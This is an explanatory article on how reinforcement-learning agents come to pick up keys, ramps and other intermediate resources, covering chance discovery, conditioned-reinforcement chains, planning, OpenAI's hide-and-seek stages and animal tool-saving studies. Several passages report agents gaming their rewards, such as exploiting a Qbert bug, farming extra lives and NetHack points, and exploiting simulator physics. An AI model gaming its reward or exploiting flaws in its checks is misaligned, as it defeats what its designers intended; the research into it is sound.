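# How reinforcement learning agents come to use intermediate resources: chance discovery, learned chains of subgoals and planning

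## The question and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. It acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated workshop, and receives a number, called the reward, when things go well. Training then shifts it towards whatever behaviour brought more reward. Trained agents often do things that earn no reward in themselves, such as picking up keys, moving ramps or gathering wood, sometimes long before any reward arrives. How an agent first came to do such a thing is a separate question from what its choice depends on after training, though the two are easy to confuse.

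### A key, a door and a chest

In a simple example, an agent starts in one corner of a small grid maze. A key lies down a side passage, and a locked door closes off the far room, which contains a chest. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run through the maze. Every other action, including taking the key and opening the door, gives a reward of 0.

The state is a complete description of the situation, which here means where the agent is, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field by the AI company OpenAI, uses "observation" for a description that may leave something out, as when the agent sees only the squares next to it. The actions are steps up, down, left and right. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto it and opens the door by walking into it with the key. The policy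 is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, and in modern work it is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. Before training, the four directions are about equally likely everywhere in the maze.

Policies for real games are the same kind of object, but larger. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019. Its policy takes the history of observations and gives a probability for each action. The policy has about 159 million adjustable parameters and selects an action roughly 20,000 times per game.

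The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards usually counted for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, gives figures that fit the maze well. With γ at 0.99, an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a discounted return of 0.99¹⁵, about 0.86; if it takes 17 steps, it gets 0.84. Discounting therefore makes slower routes slightly less valuable. It also limits how far ahead a reward can matter. At γ = 0, only the last step, which opens the chest, would count, and getting the key would have no value.

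Value is the return an agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. If the agent picks up the key with nine steps to go and then walks straight to the chest, the value at that moment is 0.99⁹, about 0.91. For an untrained agent, which wanders about and almost never gets through the door, the value at the same moment is close to zero. The value of having the key therefore depends on the policy the agent follows afterward.

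### What training changes

Policy-gradient training is a common way to improve a policy. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. For each action it took, the training program adds up the rewards that came afterwards and compares the total with what the agent could have expected from that state. It then adjusts the network so that actions which did better than expected become more likely in similar situations, and actions which did worse become less likely. In symbols, the adjustment follows the average over episodes of

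Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) × (*G*ₜ − *V*(*s*ₜ)),

where π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action, the symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise that probability, and *V*(*s*ₜ) is an estimate of the state's value. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same introduction, explains why only the rewards after an action enter the sum: whatever the agent earned earlier has no bearing on how good the action was. Course slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) put the whole method as "do more of the good stuff, less of the bad stuff".

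The agent predicts almost no reward before it first happens to open the chest, so that success reinforces every action on the way, including the step onto the key and an earlier, pointless loop around a dead end. Over many more episodes, the loop tends to drop out because episodes without it earn slightly more reward. The step onto the key remains because the agent gets no reward without it, and the calculation never refers to what the key is for.

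An agent trained this way is normally model-free. OpenAI's *Part 2* defines a model as a function that predicts state changes and rewards. An agent with a model can use it to try out moves before making them, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. A model-free agent is given no explicit model and no built-in search procedure. The term describes only what the engineers supplied, not what a large network may have learned to compute.

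### Four explanations of one step

After training, the agent goes to the key in nearly every episode. There are at least four accounts of why.

It may be a fixed habit. In that case, one or more lucky episodes made the agent more likely to walk down the side passage from that corner, and it now does so whenever it stands there, whatever the key currently leads to. Psychologists disagree about what "habit" means. A century ago Edward Thorndike proposed a law of effect, under which rewarded actions recur, and a law of exercise, under which people repeat past actions regardless of reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* revives the second. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* stresses that habits and model-free learning both respond to past rewards rather than present goals. *Characterizing Human Habits in the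 Lab* objects that model-free learning always depends on the value of outcomes, while a true habit does not. This narrower sense is more useful for the maze because it separates a bare response to a place from a response that depends on something's value. Even so, an agent's fixed habits would mostly come from past rewards, since repetition without reward gives policy-gradient training nothing to reinforce.

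The agent may instead have learned a chain of subgoals. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) build a mathematical model of animal learning around conditioned reinforcement, the process by which something that regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. In the maze, the open door becomes valuable because the chest follows it, and the key then becomes valuable because the open door follows it. When the agent reaches for the key, it needs only a learned estimate that holding the key is good, not a representation of the chest. Enquist and his co-authors think such chains can account for tool use and self-control, and perhaps for optimal behaviour in most non-human animals. This is a bold claim about animals, but it is at least a reason not to infer foresight when an artificial agent performs a long and clever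 sequence of actions.

The agent may instead be planning, in which case it takes the key because it predicts that the key will open the door and that the chest lies beyond.

Finally, the agent may have come to pursue the key for its own sake. Enquist and colleagues give the example of a dog that has often heard a click before being fed. The click becomes rewarding, and the dog will then learn new behaviour whose only outcome is the click. A comparable agent would go out of its way for keys that open nothing. The example comes from animal training, and experiments would have to show whether networks do the same. This account is also close to the chain account, because conditioned reinforcement could produce either. They differ in whether the key's value to the agent still depends on what comes after it, and a maze where every key leads to a chest cannot reveal that difference.

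An agent can also combine these mechanisms. It might plan a route to a key that it pursues as an end in itself, or follow a learned chain of subgoals as far as the door and plan only in the room behind it.

### Origin and present basis

An agent that learns by trial and error starts with a nearly random policy, and it cannot be reinforced for taking a key, for example, until it has taken one. Almost every behaviour it learns therefore began as an accident, including those that later serve a purpose. People often ask whether an agent's use of a resource is accidental or instrumental, but the question is badly formed because the same behaviour can be accidental at first and instrumental later.

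In one simulation by Enquist and colleagues, a simulated animal first waits for a larger reward by chance and later because waiting has been reinforced. The animal can take a small reward worth 1 at once, or wait and then take a larger one worth 5. Waiting brings no reward by itself and carries a small penalty of 0.2. When the animal happens to wait and then take the larger reward, the state of having waited gains value. Reaching that state then reinforces waiting, and the animal gradually abandons the small reward.

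"Accidental" describes how the behaviour first occurred, while "instrumental" describes what the trained agent's choice now depends on. All four accounts of the key are compatible with the same lucky first episode. A recording of the agent finding its first key by chance therefore doesn't rule out that it is planning a million episodes later, and proof that it plans now would not show that planning led it to the first key. The basis of the choice may also change during training, from habit to plan or from plan to habit, while the behaviour looks the same.

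The "almost" above allows for exceptions. An agent that starts by imitating human players may take its first key because they did. An agent with an accurate model of the maze could work out what a key is for by searching that model, before it has ever touched a key.

### What counts as planning

Of the four accounts, planning most needs a definition, because people may be tempted to apply the word to anything that looks purposeful. Planning generally means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) turn this into conditions that an experimenter can check. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is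 influenced by them when it acts.

The first condition excludes an agent that turns left at the corner by reflex, because it forms no plan. The second requires some sign that the agent weighs routes by where they lead. Without that sign, a researcher who reads "key, then door" from the network's internal activity could be seeing a forecast of what the agent will do out of habit. The third excludes a plan that forms inside the network but has no effect on what the agent does. A learned value does not qualify as a plan either. The value of 0.91 for holding the key summarizes how well things tend to go from there, without representing the door or the chest.

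Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning required the agent to consult an explicit model of the world, as MuZero does when it runs a tree search over a model it has learned. By that standard a model-free agent cannot plan, regardless of what it computes internally. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way, which they consider close to how classical AI and neuroscience already use the word "planning". They also limit themselves to decision-time planning, which happens while the agent is choosing, and exclude background planning, in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy.

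The drawback of the looser definition is that "somehow" covers many mechanisms, and it may be hard to distinguish a rich set of learned rules of thumb from prediction. But the stricter definition would settle the question about model-free agents before anyone had examined them.

### Why a good score does not decide

All four agents open the chest. If they take the same route, they earn the same return, so their scores in the original maze cannot distinguish them.

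The same problem turned up in research on people. In the two-step task, a standard laboratory test of planning, volunteers choose between two options. Each option leads to one of two further choices 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent of the time. These further choices pay out money with probabilities that change slowly. A planner can use its knowledge of which option leads where, while a model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat choices that were rewarded. In the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning did not improve accuracy on this task. Researchers therefore look at the pattern of choices instead of the winnings, but the pattern can also mislead. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that under certain conditions model-free strategies can produce choices that look model-based.

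A poor score is also weak evidence about whether an agent plans. OpenAI warns that an agent with a flawed model of its environment can do well according to that model but terribly in the real environment. For example, it might carefully plan a route to a chest that exists only in its model.

In large systems, the first thing to check is whether the agent was rewarded for acquiring the resource itself. The heroes in Dota 2 gather gold and buy items that make them stronger. Berner and colleagues report that their reward function gave reward for collecting resources as well as for winning, and that hand-written scripts, not the policy, fixed the order in which heroes bought items. The purchase of a particular item is therefore not evidence that the policy planned ahead.

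The strongest behavioural case for planning in a model-free agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes why the designers of one model-free network believed that it plans: it learned from comparatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and did better when given extra computation. The version that Bush and colleagues trained solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. They still treated the question as open because complicated learned heuristics might produce the same performance, so they examined the network's internal activity.

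We can learn more from an agent's behaviour after something changes. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that an agent that relies on stored values cannot adjust to a change until it has experienced the consequences, whereas one that consults a model can adjust quickly. If the chest is removed from the maze or the door is left open, the four agents no longer have the same reason to fetch the key.

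## How agents find strategies by chance

An untrained agent can only get its first key by chance, and how long that takes depends mostly on how many correct actions it must take in a row.

### The odds of a lucky run

Suppose an agent has five actions. The hider in *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), a study with first-person vision, has exactly that many: it can move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or stand still. Suppose also that the untrained policy picks each action with equal probability and that only one particular run of ten actions leads to a reward. The chance of producing that run on any one attempt is

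(1/5)¹⁰ = 1 in 9,765,625.

This is only the average wait. The agent has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 9,765,625 attempts, and it needs about 29 million attempts to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Until the first success, every attempt earns zero, even one with nine correct actions, so the agent has no reward to learn from.

If the first five of the ten actions earn a reward by themselves, the agent has a (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125, chance of finding them at random. Once training has made them routine, it has the same chance of finding the other five. Leaving aside the practice in between, the two discoveries take about 6,250 attempts on average instead of nearly ten million. An agent that never got better at the first half would still have only a 1 in 9,765,625 (3,125 × 3,125) chance of completing the whole run.

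Once the agent has succeeded, training raises the probability of each action in the run. The probability of the whole run is the product of these probabilities, so small increases have large effects. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used form of policy-gradient training, discourages large changes to the policy. At a common setting, raising an action's probability by more than a fifth in one round does not improve the training objective any further. But a rise from 0.20 to 0.24 at each of ten steps makes the whole run about six times as likely. When each action has a probability of 0.5, the chance of completing the ten steps is 1 in 1,024, and at 0.9 it is 35 per cent. A strategy can therefore be practically absent for most of training and then quickly become common, without any moment of insight by the agent.

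Finding a strategy by chance is easier in real environments than in this example in one respect, because many different runs of actions will bring an agent to a ramp. It is also harder, because a useful strategy in a physics simulator may take dozens of steps. Making more attempts helps up to a point. Madrona, a game engine for research, can simulate 32,000 copies of a hide-and-seek game at once on a single graphics processor. With that many copies, each would need only about 305 attempts to find the run of ten, but about three billion to find a run of twenty.

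Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards, but these can also go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents manage this so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers commonly use the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

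### A bug that nobody knew about

One of the clearest cases of chance discovery comes from a method even simpler than policy-gradient training. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, a technique from the 1970s. The program starts with a network whose 1.7 million parameters are random. In each round, it makes 798 copies, adds random noise to each copy's parameters and runs each copy through one game. It then builds the next network from a weighted average of the best copies, usually the top 50, which it selects by final score without evaluating individual actions.

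In the game Qbert, the player hops between platforms. One trained network completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the game did not move on to the second level, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and his co-authors did not know why the game did this. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, the previous best score was around 24,000, and the game's original developers, who had made a different version, were unaware of the bug.

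Nobody could have built knowledge of this bug into the network, and the program had no model of the game from which to predict it. A random change to the parameters produced hopping that triggered the bug, and selection kept the change because the score was enormous. The evidence that the strategy began by chance is therefore about as strong as such evidence can be. It is less clear what the trained network's hopping depended on. From slightly different starting conditions, the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. This looks more like a brittle routine than a skill the network can use whenever it would raise the score, although the bug itself may also not trigger reliably.

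The evolution strategy found a second trick in Qbert that did not rely on a bug. The agent waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeated this indefinitely instead of finishing the level. The trick came from the same random noise and selection by score, though someone who saw only the finished behaviour might well call it a cunning sacrifice.

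### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The Qbert agent needed one lucky discovery. In the best-known example of a series of such discoveries, agents learned to use tools without any reward for doing so. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, describes teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers, among three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

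A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At every step after that, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of −10 for going too far outside the arena, so agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

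The agents receive the positions and velocities of whatever is in front of them and in view, along with readings from 30 distance sensors, but no images. They learn by PPO and self-play, so their opponents are also learning and stay at about the same level. During training, a separate network estimates value from the full state of the arena, including things the agents cannot see. Without this extra information, training with the same amount of computing never got past the third of the stages below.

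| Stage | What the agents do | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | early training |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a fort | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and jump in | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | about 110 million |
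| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the fort | about 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the unused boxes before building their fort | about 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues, who did three independent training runs. The counts are approximate. In a separate comparison of training settings, Baker and colleagues reported that the fourth stage arrived after 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training.

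The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. In the fifth, which they call box surfing, an agent standing on a box grabs it and pushes, and the box moves with it. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not on the ground. Dharna and colleagues recount that an early version of the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up a movable wall and run away behind it forever. Hiders also found that a ramp pushed into a corner at a certain angle would pass through the outer wall and out of the game. Random variation can find behaviors that the simulator permits but its designers never considered.

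### How opponents break up a long strategy

A hider in the sixth stage locks the ramps and spare boxes, builds a fort and stays inside it. An untrained hider would almost never do all this by accident, since the odds are far worse than those of the ten-action run. Even if it did, most of the effort would be wasted, because untrained seekers don't use ramps or ride boxes.

Competition rewards the parts of a strategy one at a time. Against seekers that only chase, a hider that happens to block their view with a box for a few steps earns a few points, because reward arrives at every step. A better barrier earns more, so hiders can probably progress to building forts through small improvements. Once forts cut off most of the seekers' reward, a seeker that happens to climb a ramp beside a fort and drop in gains a lot, whereas the same climb would have gained it little before. When seekers do this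 regularly, a hider that happens to drag a ramp away does better than one that leaves it. By then hiders can already drag and lock boxes, so they have learned most of the behaviour they need.

The timing is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The hiders took another 10 million episodes to learn ramp defence, which reuses their existing skills. The seekers took a further 270 million to learn box surfing. To box surf, a seeker must bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, hold it and push, and most of that sequence is useless until the last part works.

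Baker and colleagues call the process an autocurriculum, a series of tasks that competing agents create for one another. The reward rule stays the same, but the behaviour that earns the reward keeps changing. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Baker compared a new skill to a beneficial mutation, which the agents keep and which forces their opponents to adapt. The comparison also fits Qbert, although the game did not adapt to the player.

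With competition, unlike with a hand-made score such as NetHack's, designers don't have to guess in advance which intermediate steps to reward, but they also have less control over the result. In one variant, seekers earned reward by collecting food, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still immobile and trapped them there with boxes.

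A designer can also set the steps by hand. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), a small follow-up, hiders learned more quickly to drag an object into an opening when they worked up through graded levels than when they started at level four.

### Scale and variety

To reach all six stages, the agents needed enough experience behind each update as well as competition. Baker and colleagues normally used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play, each ten steps long. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed more hours but only slightly more episodes to reach ramp defence, the fourth stage. Runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged, according to the paper. OpenAI's web article on the project says more cautiously that these runs did not reach the fourth stage in the episodes allotted to them, so they might have reached it eventually.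 A plausible reason for the difference is that a rare success appears in only a few stretches of play, and in a small batch, random variation in the other stretches can hide its effect.

The number of stages also depended on how much the games varied. In the standard arena, the team sizes, the number and shape of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls all change from game to game. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and kept everything else random, they saw four stages instead of six. With no walls and only one agent on each side, they saw two, and the hiders ran around carrying boxes as shields. But with random walls and starting positions, all six stages appeared even with one agent on each side and a fixed set of seven boxes.

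A more varied game can be easier to learn because some of its layouts are easy to solve by chance. Among millions of random layouts, some will start a hider in a room with a single gap and a box right beside it. A few lucky pushes then make a fort, and the hider can later extend the habit to harder layouts. These easy games work much like a reward placed halfway to the goal.

### Rewarding curiosity instead

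Agents might also come to handle objects if they were rewarded for novelty. Baker and colleagues tried this in the same kind of arena, without the game. Their main method counts how often an agent has been in each state and gives a reward of 0.1/√*N* for the *N*th visit, so a first visit earns 0.1 and a hundredth earns 0.01. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved boxes a great deal. When it covered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, box movement fell sharply. With so much detail, almost any movement leads to a state that counts as new, so the agent gains little extra novelty by moving boxes in particular. A more elaborate curiosity method, which rewards an agent for observations that a second network predicts badly, did only slightly better.

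Novelty therefore led to extensive use of objects only when the researchers had decided beforehand that box positions were the interesting part, and even then OpenAI's article describes the movement as seemingly undirected. The comparison is rather loose, since it measures how far agents and boxes travelled and relies on observers' judgement for the rest. Dharna and colleagues include an account of the same underlying difficulty by Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent left the first room and then got stuck in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

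### Did the agents mean to do it?

Besides reporting that tool use emerged, Baker and colleagues write that "agents intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". The evidence supports "to suit their needs" well if "needs" means reward. Training kept fort-building because forts keep hiders out of sight, which earns them reward. When ramps made the forts unsafe, the hiders' behaviour changed in a way that made the forts safe again.

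The word "intentionally" is harder to justify. The changes from one stage to the next took millions of games and happened because the training program adjusted the networks. They show that training reinforces behavior that works, but not whether a hider drags a ramp away because it predicts that a seeker will climb it or because dragging ramps away has usually gone well. Training may also have reinforced some movements that contributed nothing, only because they came before a success.

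The researchers also gave the agents five new tasks to test whether they had learned something more general. In most of them, they reset the final layer of the trained network before training it further. They compared its performance with that of a network that started from scratch and one that had learned from curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better than both on three tasks: locking a hidden box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at tracking how many boxes had disappeared behind each of two walls. For that task, the researchers froze the network and trained only a new output on top of it.

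The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which is close to what hiders do in every game. The hide-and-seek agents ended at the same level as agents with no earlier training and took slightly longer to get there. If hiders had learned a general idea of boxes as barriers, they would probably at least have learned this task faster. On the two construction tasks, networks from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as networks from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are present in the network but too entangled with everything else to be easily reused. Igor Mordatch, who supervised the research, told Quanta Magazine that it was unclear whether the agents organise their knowledge in a humanlike way.

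These results are evidence against the agents having a broad understanding of shelter, but they are weaker evidence about whether the agents acted intentionally in the original game. An agent that planned well how to hide from seekers could still do badly on the cylinder task, because that task has a different reward and a single agent, and because the reset layer is the one that turns the network's internal activity into actions.

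Baker and colleagues trained other agents on versions of hide-and-seek in which hiders could also earn reward by eating food while hidden, and these hiders built their forts around the food. Training can therefore teach hiders to build a fort where it helps them earn a second reward. Because these agents had practised with the food from the start, the result does not show that a trained hider can choose a new place for its fort when its situation changes.

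In more relevant tests, the researchers gave trained agents, without further training, games with four to six hiders, three or four ramps, or more boxes than before. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, so their policies did not depend on the exact numbers used in training. But forts were still as useful in these games, and ramps as dangerous, as they had been in training. Baker and colleagues did not report a test in which shelter was visibly pointless, for instance because a fixed wall sealed off the seekers for the whole game. In such a test, a hider that builds forts to stay hidden would have much less reason to build one, while a hider acting from fixed habit would probably still do so.

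### The same game with agents that already know what a ramp is

A recent version of the experiment depends much less on chance. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the company MirroS, the players are agents built on a large pretrained model. One hider prepares the scene, then one seeker takes over. They see the arena through generated first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, they record what they have learned in a "playbook", initially empty, for use in the next round. Hiders were building a shelter from panels by the fourth round, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by the tenth, within 50 games.

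MirroS's researchers warn against comparing these 50 games with the 100 million of 2019 as a direct measure of efficiency. The 2019 agents started from random networks and had to discover by accident that ramps are useful. The new agents had general knowledge of objects and tools from their pretraining, and quite possibly of the famous hide-and-seek experiment too. They still had to learn how to carry out the idea in this arena. Their first use of a ramp was therefore not a chance discovery in the sense that the Qbert exploit was.

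In one recorded game, one of these agents, playing as a seeker, jumped from a ramp, fell short of the wall, moved the ramp closer and tried again. It made this correction within a single game, with no training in between, which the 2019 stages cannot show. However, a single selected episode is weak evidence.

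## How value passes back along a chain of steps

During the first 96 steps of each hide-and-seek game, the hiders moved ramps and locked boxes, although no agent could earn a reward yet. Training can produce this behaviour without foresight if the value of a reward passes back, one step at a time, to whatever usually comes before it. Psychologists first studied this process in animals.

### Inborn and learned rewards

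In the simplest form of conditioned reinforcement, a dog that has often heard a click before food will work for the click alone. The click has become a conditioned reinforcer because the dog has learned to value it, whereas food is a primary reinforcer, whose value is inborn.

The process can repeat. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, gives the example of a dog that hears the command "shake", lifts a paw and gets food. Since food tends to follow the command, the command also gains value. The dog will then learn whatever leads the trainer to give the command, such as coming over and sitting down, even though sitting is two steps away from the food. Enquist and colleagues report that trainers have used such methods with well over 100 species.

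### Two kinds of value and a rule for choosing

The model that Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda published in 2016, and that Lind applied two years later to animal planning, has two kinds of memory. One stores the value of responding to a stimulus S with a behaviour B, written *v*(S→B). The other stores the value of the stimulus itself, *w*(S). When the animal perceives S, does B and then meets a new stimulus S′, both memories change:

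Δ*v*(S→B) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S→B)]

Δ*w*(S) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

Here Δ means "the change in", *u*(S′) is the inborn value of whatever came next, and *w*(S′) is its learned value. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each memory moves towards the new total. The model allows a different rate for each memory, but Lind used 0.2 for both.

Without *w*, the first equation is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic model of simple learning. Under that rule, an animal can learn only the last action before the food, because the earlier actions bring no food themselves. With *w* included, an action can gain value just by leading to a stimulus that already has value.

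The animal then chooses among its possible behaviours with probability

Pr(S→B) = exp(β*v*(S→B)) / Σ exp(β*v*(S→B′)),

where the sum covers everything it could do. If β is 0, it picks at random. If β is large, it nearly always picks the behaviour with the highest value. At β = 1, Lind's setting, a behaviour worth 6 is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as one worth 2. The animal only compares stored numbers for the stimulus in front of it, and the choice involves no prediction of what will come two or three steps later.

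### The same rule in machine learning

Temporal-difference learning, a standard family of methods in reinforcement learning, adjusts the estimated value of a state after each step:

Δ*V*(*s*) = α × [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Replacing the reward *r* with *u* and *V* with *w*, and setting the discount factor γ to 1, gives the second equation above. The animal model has no discounting, but it gives each unrewarded step a small penalty, which, like discounting, makes long routes less attractive. The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between what the agent expected before the step and what it has reason to expect after it.

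It may seem odd to correct one estimate with another. Enquist and colleagues explain why this works. If *P*(S,S′) is the probability of going from S to S′, correct values have to satisfy

*w*(S) = Σ *P*(S,S′) × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′)].

The value of a stimulus must equal the average reward at the next one plus the average value from there on. This is a Bellman equation, the basis of dynamic programming, which computes the best behaviour from complete knowledge of the environment. An animal lacks that knowledge, but the learning rule changes *w*(S) on average by α times the difference between the two sides of the equation, so experience gradually reduces the difference. The value of the last step before the food becomes accurate first because the food's value is fixed, and the values of earlier steps follow. With small learning rates and continued exploration, the values should end up close to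 the correct ones.

Many policy-gradient programs use the same idea. They evaluate an action partly by the estimated value of the state it leads to, instead of waiting for the full return. Training can then reinforce picking up a key as soon as the estimated value of holding a key is high.

### A full chest and an empty one

For example, suppose that in the maze with the key, the door and the chest, the chest is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, all learned values start at 0, and there are no costs or discounting. Suppose also that the agent completes the whole route on every trial. Below, "key" means the state of holding the key, and "door" the state of having opened the door.

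On trial 1, the agent goes from the key to the door. The door has no value yet, so the key gains none. The agent then opens the chest, and the door's value rises halfway to 1, reaching 0.5. On trial 2, the door is already worth 0.5, so the key's value rises halfway to 0.5, reaching 0.25. After trial 4, someone empties the chest.

| Trial | Chest | Value of the door | Value of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
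| 1 | full | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | full | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | full | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 4 | full | 0.9375 | 0.6875 |
| 5 | empty | 0.469 | 0.8125 |
| 6 | empty | 0.234 | 0.641 |
| 7 | empty | 0.117 | 0.438 |

On trial 5, the agent takes the key and reaches a door still worth 0.9375, so the key's value goes up. The agent then finds the chest empty, and the door's value drops by half. The agent has now seen that the key no longer leads to a reward, yet it values the key more than ever. The key's value starts to fall on trial 6, because the door it leads to has already lost value.

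The tendency to fetch the key, a *v*-value from the first equation, lags even further behind because it depends on the key's value when the agent reached it. It is 0.5 after trial 5, rises to 0.656 after trial 6, and falls only on trial 7, slightly, to 0.648. In a longer chain, a drop in value takes at least one more trial to pass back through each further step.

The size of the lag depends on the method. A program that updated every action with the episode's full return would make fetching the key less likely as soon as trial 5 ended. But under either method, the key's value reflects only how useful the key was in the past. An agent that planned with a model of the maze could find the chest empty on trial 5 and not fetch the key on trial 6, so devaluing a reward is a useful test of whether an agent uses a model.

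### Apes and ravens that save tools

In animals, such a chain can look much like foresight. *Apes save tools for future use* (Mulcahy and Call, 2006) reports that bonobos and orangutans chose a suitable tool, carried it away and kept it until they could use it one or 14 hours later. Each ape had first learned to use a tube or a hook to get food from an apparatus. The researchers then blocked the apparatus and let the ape choose among useful and useless objects before it went to a waiting room. According to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, the apes came back with a suitable tool and got the food about 30 per cent of the time in the one-hour test. One orangutan, Dokana, brought the right tool nearly every time.

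*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) extended the idea to birds, with delays of up to 17 hours. Five hand-raised ravens learned to use a particular stone to open an apparatus, to exchange a token (a bottle cap) with a person for food, or both. They also learned that certain other objects were useless. In the tests, each bird chose one object from a tray and could use it only after a wait. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a piece of food less attractive than the later reward.

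| Experiment, in the order run | Wait | Food on the tray | Chance level | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | no | 25% | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | yes | 20% | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 2 | 17 hours | no | 25% | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 4 | none | yes | 20% | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

When the tray held the food but no stone or token, the ravens took the food every time. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan for the future as flexibly as apes do.

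### What the simulations reproduced

Lind simulated 500 animals going through the training and tests of both studies. They began with no preference for any object. The main reward was worth 6, the lesser food was worth 2, and each active behaviour carried a penalty of 0.1. Lind used the same learning settings throughout, which limited how far the model could be tuned to fit each result.

The long waits are less of an obstacle for the model than they appear. In training, food came soon after the animal used the right object, so the object already had value when the first test began. The animal only has to keep that value in long-term memory, and such memories can last a long time. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, describe an orangutan that, after a two-year break, passed a memory test of a trained exchange with five correct trials out of five.

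The simulated animals, like the real ones, chose the useful object more often than chance, and they reproduced several finer patterns. The apes' performance rose over the two experiments with the tube and fell when the hook replaced it. The ravens did worse when there was food on the tray, and they chose almost perfectly in experiment 4. The ravens did better overall than the apes, which Lind attributes to their training. The apes had no session to learn that the other objects were useless, and some had as few as five practice trials with the hook, while the ravens had 35 with the token. At Lind's learning rate, leaving aside costs and starting values, the value of picking up an object reaches about half that of the food after eight rewarded trials and more than 99 per cent after 35.

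When Lind removed *w* from the model, the simulated animals did not learn to prefer the useful object, and the simulated ravens took the lesser food more and more often. The match with the real animals therefore depends on conditioned reinforcement.

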